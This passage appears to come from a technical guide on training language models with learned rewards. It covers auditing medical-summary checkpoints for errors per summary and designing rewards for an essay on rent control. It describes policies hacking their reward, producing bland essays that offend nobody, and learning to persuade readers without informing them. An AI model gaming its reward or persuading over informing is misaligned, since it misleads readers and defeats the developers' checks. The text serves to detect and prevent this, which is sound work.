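For the audit, clinicians who haven't seen the rubric should compare summaries from successive checkpoints and check random claims against the trial reports. They should count errors per summary as well as per claim. If a policy goes from 10 claims per summary with a 5% error rate to 30 with a 4% error rate, each claim is more reliable, but the average summary goes from 0.5 errors to 1.2. Small samples can miss such changes, because an error rate of 5% measured on 200 claims is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. A model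 can help clinicians decide where to look. In one study in the survey, an auditing agent with no view of the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had hacked its reward.

The developer should keep the last checkpoint before errors per summary rise or clinicians begin to prefer earlier versions, even if the reward is still climbing.

### An essay on a disputed policy

Suppose the task is an essay on whether a city should introduce rent control. The developer can grade the facts as in the medical summary, but no signal can determine which verdict is right. One solution is to assign a side in the prompt. All the rollouts in a group then argue the same side, so if reviewers favour that side, every score rises equally and the bias cancels. If the policy could choose the side, training would amplify even a small bias in the reward model.

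People who hold the opposing view can judge whether the essay states it fairly. To score the quality of the argument, the developer can fit separate reward models to the judgments of supporters and opponents of rent control and use the lower of the two scores, so that flattering one group can't offset a low score from the other. The policy may then learn to produce bland essays that offend nobody, or to select evidence that both groups accept because they don't know what is missing. A rubric can require a definite argument and the strongest evidence against it, but its author must know that evidence.

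The developer can audit the result by asking the model for essays on both sides of the same question and comparing their errors and omissions. The developer should also test readers' factual knowledge of rent control before and after they read the essays. If readers approve more of essays from later checkpoints but are no better informed after reading them, the policy is learning to persuade readers without informing them.

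This task needs the shortest training of the three because its main signal is the easiest to exploit. DeepSeek used preference rewards for 400 steps, which is a precedent for keeping that stage short, though the right number depends on the model and the reward. Training should stop at the first checkpoint where approval rises without a matching rise in readers' accuracy, or where people who hold the view the essay opposes start rating its account of that view as less fair.
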